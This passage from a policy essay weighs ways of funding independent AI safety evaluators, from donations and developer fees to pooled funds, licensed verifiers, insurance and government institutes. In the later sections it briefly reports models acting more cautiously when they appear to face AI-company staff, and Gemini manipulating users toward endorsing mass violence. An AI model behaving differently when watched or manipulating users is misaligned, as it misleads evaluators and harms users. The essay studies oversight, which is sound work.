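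| Pooled fund | The developer can't stop the fee | $0.8m | $0.5m | Leniency |
| Licensed verifier | Exposure also costs it a licence worth $20m | $2.0m | $1.5m | Leniency |
| Compulsory insurance | The flaw adds one point to the chance of a $500m claim, which the insurer would pay | $2.0m | $5.0m | Honesty |
| Government evaluator with a legal right of access | No fee or access to lose | $0 | $0.5m | Honesty |

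Most of these results could change with other numbers, so the table doesn't rank the proposals, but it does show how little it would take to improve some of them. A guaranteed right of access would make honesty the better choice for the evaluator under donations and under a pooled fund, because it would no longer lose anything by being honest. A regulator that caught 7% of false reports instead of 5% would do the same for licensed verifiers.

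### Donations only

An evaluator funded by donations can study what it likes and publish results no client would pay for. METR, which refuses developers' money, says in *Why donate?* that it relies on "a wide range of independent donors".

Philanthropy now looks more capable of funding evaluators than it once did. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for a joint METR and RAND project on testing for dangerous capabilities, of which about $17 million went to METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). By August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million in six months. Commitments are not the same as money received, and few evaluators could raise so much. But money may no longer be METR's main constraint, since its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggled to hire enough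 researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Donors have interests too. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in an independent newsletter, describes several large funds whose money reaches the same few AI safety organisations. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. Even a $10.9 million programme at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, was a partnership with Open Philanthropy. When one donor supplies half an evaluator's income, the donor's grants replace the developer's fees in the model, and the donor can punish reports it dislikes. A donor that expects AI to end in disaster might punish a favourable report.

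The usual response is to have many donors, so that losing one does little damage. The newsletter credits METR with moving away from the dominant funders, and METR now lists supporters as different as the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. This works less well if the donors share a view of AI or a financial stake in it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR answered that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Both can be right, because METR's answer doesn't cover investors in those companies.

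Large donations may also make access more valuable to an evaluator. METR raised the $71 million partly for risk assessments and incident investigations, and it can't do many of those unless developers give it access.

### Market fees with safeguards

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "You need an ecosystem, you need a viable business model for this." Evaluation can be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a tester who wanted to measure how well models exploit unpublished software flaws. That would mean buying information about real flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each and bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Supporters of fees, such as Apollo, think the developer should pay such costs, and that charging normal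 prices will attract enough people to the field to keep up with the models.

Fees are less of a problem when the payer wants the truth. Vals AI is a start-up that tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers and other professionals. *Series A* (Krishnan, 2026) announced that the company had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, in a round led by the venture capital firm a16z, and that its revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025. Some large companies use its results to decide which models to build on. A bank choosing a model loses money if the test overrates the wrong one, so it has good reason to pay for an honest evaluation. But it has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because most of that harm would fall on other people. Developers have the most reason to buy safety tests, but they also have the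 most to lose if the results are bad.

Anthropic's deal with Accenture is by far the largest example of paid evaluation. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Stanciuc pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could hurt its own sales.

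A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among its requirements for evaluators, including holding no shares in the company under evaluation and not depending on it financially. Accenture can argue that it meets this requirement because it is a large consulting firm with many other clients. It would have much more trouble meeting the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an embedded evaluator have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. The Forum set out that condition in a letter published on the day Anthropic announced the deal.

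A big firm has more reputation to lose, which raises C and is a reasonable argument for hiring one, but Arthur Andersen's reputation did not prevent its audit failures at Enron. Other safeguards therefore try to raise the chance of exposure. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN accepts that people will always suspect a "pay-for-play business" of partiality. He proposes accreditors, which oversee the auditors and check that they follow the rules. Accreditors would help with faked scores and skipped tests, but much less with the softened sentence, unless they could read the evaluator's drafts and see the same confidential evidence.

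Anthropic wants pooled or government funding to replace direct payment of evaluators in the long term, and until then it plans to use different arrangements for different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

### A fund pooled from developers

In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that each leading company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At the time, that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and rotate those working with any one company after a set period.

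Their model is the German inspection association TÜV, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs joined together after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. The entrepreneurs all owned boilers and shared an interest in preventing explosions. AI developers may have a similar shared interest, because a disaster at one company would probably bring regulation for all of them.

Developers could easily afford this. If all six companies that signed the White House Accord contributed at those rates, the fund would have $60 million to $300 million. Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the top rate.

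The fund would end the evaluator's dependence on one client's fee but might make it dependent on all the clients together. Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, should bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. If several companies disliked the same evaluator, the fund's managers would feel pressure, and any company could threaten to stop paying. Rivals might also lobby for tests that suit their own models.

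Koivula and Tlaie expected some of this. They wanted an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with input from civil society as well as industry, a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. These are good protections, but a voluntary fund has few ways to punish a member who can leave. A law could fix that by making the payments compulsory, and it could also require developers to give evaluators access. Without an access requirement, a developer could pay its contribution in full and still refuse to let the fund's evaluators in.

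### Licensed private verifiers

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed the idea of independent verification organisations as "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. Policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom turned it into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers.

Supporters of private verifiers argue that legislators understand AI models less well than the companies that build them, and that a rule written this year may be useless next year. Private verifiers could keep up because they would compete to find better and cheaper tests. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by one of the idea's originators at Fathom, compares verification to an independent crash test. On this view, transparency laws leave developers "grading their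 own homework", while a verifier tests the product itself.

Under most of these schemes, the developer would choose and pay its verifier, which AI Frontiers considered the key design flaw. Competition among verifiers makes this problem worse. If one of five verifiers is known to be lenient, a developer facing a difficult test can switch to it, and the other four will notice. In the model, this option to switch raises q.

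Defenders reply that a verifier has much more to fear from losing its licence, and with it every client, than from losing one developer. This works only if the government can tell when a verifier has been too lenient. But the argument for private verifiers was that governments don't understand these models well enough to write the rules, so an agency may not recognise a lax certificate until something goes wrong.

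Checking a sample of test results is easier than regulating everything. In Gujarat, somebody re-checked a random 20% of pollution readings, so the regulator didn't need to measure every chimney. A licensing agency could similarly choose and hire a second verifier to repeat some of the first one's tests. It could also assign verifiers to developers, which would remove most of the verifiers' incentive to be lenient.

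Supporters disagree about whether developers should have to buy oversight. Under Hadfield's proposal, they must, while Fathom describes a voluntary scheme in which companies seek certification because it proves they met a higher standard. A voluntary certificate has to appeal to companies, and one of the easiest ways to make it appealing is to make it easy to get. Fathom acknowledges in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that voluntary standards bind only those who opt in, and that only government can set mandatory baselines for everyone.

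### Compulsory liability insurance

AI Frontiers proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead. An insurer has to pay for the damage from a flaw it overlooks, so it has a reason to assess the risk accurately even if nobody would catch a false report. Competing on leniency also loses money eventually, because the insurer that wins a client by taking the most relaxed view of the risk has to pay the claims.

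The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, explained why insurers tend to reduce risk as well as measure it. An insurer with safer customers can charge lower premiums, which attract more customers, and once it has sold a policy, it saves money whenever an accident is prevented. Car insurers therefore pay for safety training and monitor how people drive. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia that improved firefighters' equipment and encouraged people to build in brick. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recommends following this precedent for AI.

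Fires were common enough for insurers to count, but insurers have few records of serious AI accidents. They also can't check which models customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Cyber insurers had the same trouble. Most victims kept attacks secret, so early policies mainly covered data breaches, which state laws required companies to report, as the Institute for Law & AI noted. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. Meanwhile, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

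One reply is that mandatory audits would supply the missing information, and Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* quotes an argument of this kind. The reply is partly circular, because insurance was supposed to replace the audits that developers buy. But if the insurer hires the auditor, whoever is paying for the report wants it to be accurate. Mandatory incident reporting would also help, both here and under every other arrangement.

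A bigger difficulty is that an insurer's losses stop at the limit of the policy. In the example, it worries about a $500 million claim. It has no financial reason to distinguish between a flaw that could cause $500 million of damage and one that could cause $500 billion. Two proposals try to extend the cover:

- AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a high yield and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Regulators could make this cover mandatory.
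- Trout (2024) proposed that the government itself should cover the largest losses. Developers above a certain size of model would have to join and pay fees that reflect their risk, so the government could reward safer conduct directly without going through an insurer.

Trout also conceded that a government, like an insurer, can't pay for an existential catastrophe, so the prospect of having to pay gives it no extra reason to prevent one.

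### Government evaluators

A public institute doesn't need a developer's fee, and a law could give it access that no developer can withdraw. It may also have classified information that private testers lack. For example, an intelligence agency may have seen a hostile state try to use a model in ways a private tester would have to guess at. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credited the American and British institutes with deep expertise in national security, including cybersecurity. But Anthropic gave those institutes access voluntarily, so they didn't yet have the legal guarantee that makes government evaluators look so good in the table.

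Public bodies struggle to find staff. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, wrote that the EU's AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity. It described a $500,000 grant to the nonprofit FAR.AI to develop evaluations for the Office's consortium on manipulation. Founders Pledge was explaining why its grants were needed, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. A charity's donors are paying for part of a regulator's work, and the organisation they fund has also tested a model for OpenAI. More money could solve some of this, but if METR can't hire enough people with $71 million, a ministry on civil-service pay scales will probably do worse.

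The other objection is that a government-funded institute may face political pressure. CNBC reported that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and was unwilling to slow an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. An institute that depends on a government with those views could lose funding if it published an alarming report. A different government might want an alarming report about a company that had annoyed it. Both cases fit the model if F stands for next year's budget.

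Supporters can point to central banks and statistics offices, which deliver bad news to ministers fairly often because the law protects their leaders and publication dates. An AI institute could have the same protections. Having more than one institute would also help. According to The Straits Times, Microsoft's Satya Nadella has warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, and his warning applies to governments too.

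### The view that evaluation gives false comfort

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator has found the flaw. An evaluator that can't find it will write a favourable report in good faith, whoever pays. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results mean much outside the test's settings. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce found models behave slightly differently depending on whom they seem to be talking to, and are more cautious with people from AI companies.

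*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and calls outside evaluation harmful. It makes three main arguments:

1. Evaluation only matters if a bad result has consequences. The essay's author knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or constrained.
2. Developers should have to prove that their work won't cause a catastrophe. Evaluation reverses this, because companies carry on until somebody else proves danger.
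3. Evaluators aren't independent, but their silence reassures people. The author wrote that insiders had described being unable to criticise developers publicly for fear of losing access.

The third argument concerns the fear of losing access, which the model represents with its access term. The people who describe this fear say they feel it themselves, but they are anonymous, so it is hard to know how common it is.

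Commenters disagreed with much of the rest. One listed laws that already regulate AI, including the EU's AI Act, and wrote that evaluators had often helped get them passed. The same commenter compared evaluation to early drug regulation in the United States, where manufacturers didn't have to prove that drugs worked until 1962. The government could impose that duty only because earlier laws had built up the institutions. Another commenter thought legislators would find it easier to demand testing if competent testers already existed.

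The first argument now looks too strong. Founders Pledge reported that after FAR.AI showed Google's Gemini manipulating users into endorsing mass violence, Google cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. That is a real consequence, though a voluntary one. The essay's argument about laws is stronger. Even Illinois, which will require audits, lets developers write the frameworks they have to follow.

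Evaluators embedded in companies may become reluctant to criticise the staff, and none of the payment schemes addresses this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a desk and go to Friday staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them out of the office isn't a good solution. Rotating auditors is probably the best available option.

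### Disagreements about facts and about values

Data would settle some of these arguments, but nobody has published a count of how often developers drop evaluators after harsh reports, so q is a guess. METR's experience suggests that q may be low for a famous evaluator. It embarrassed OpenAI in August 2026 and still got an agreement in November, though with a narrower scope than it had proposed. Developers might be less forgiving of a small evaluator that journalists don't follow. Licensing depends on whether an agency can spot a lenient verifier, which researchers could test by planting flaws in models. Insurance depends on whether insurers can price the risk, which they will learn slowly and partly from accidents. Open Philanthropy expected tighter security requirements to make outside evaluation harder, so access may get scarcer whoever pays.

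Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. People who think a company should pay for the risks it creates will prefer fees, pooled contributions or insurance. Those who think safety is a public good may prefer taxes, even if developers' money is easier to get. People also disagree about who may decide how much risk is acceptable. Fathom, which wants private verifiers, still leaves that decision to government because the legitimacy to make it "cannot be borrowed, purchased, or self-declared." People who distrust the current government more than the market will find this less reassuring.

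Insurance also relies on the assumption that money can make up for the harm, which is sensible for lost sales but poor for deaths on a large scale. ControlAI's adviser and the evaluators' defenders are similarly divided over the burden of proof. Even if they agreed that a model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster and that its evaluator was completely honest, they could disagree about whether the developer should be allowed to release it.
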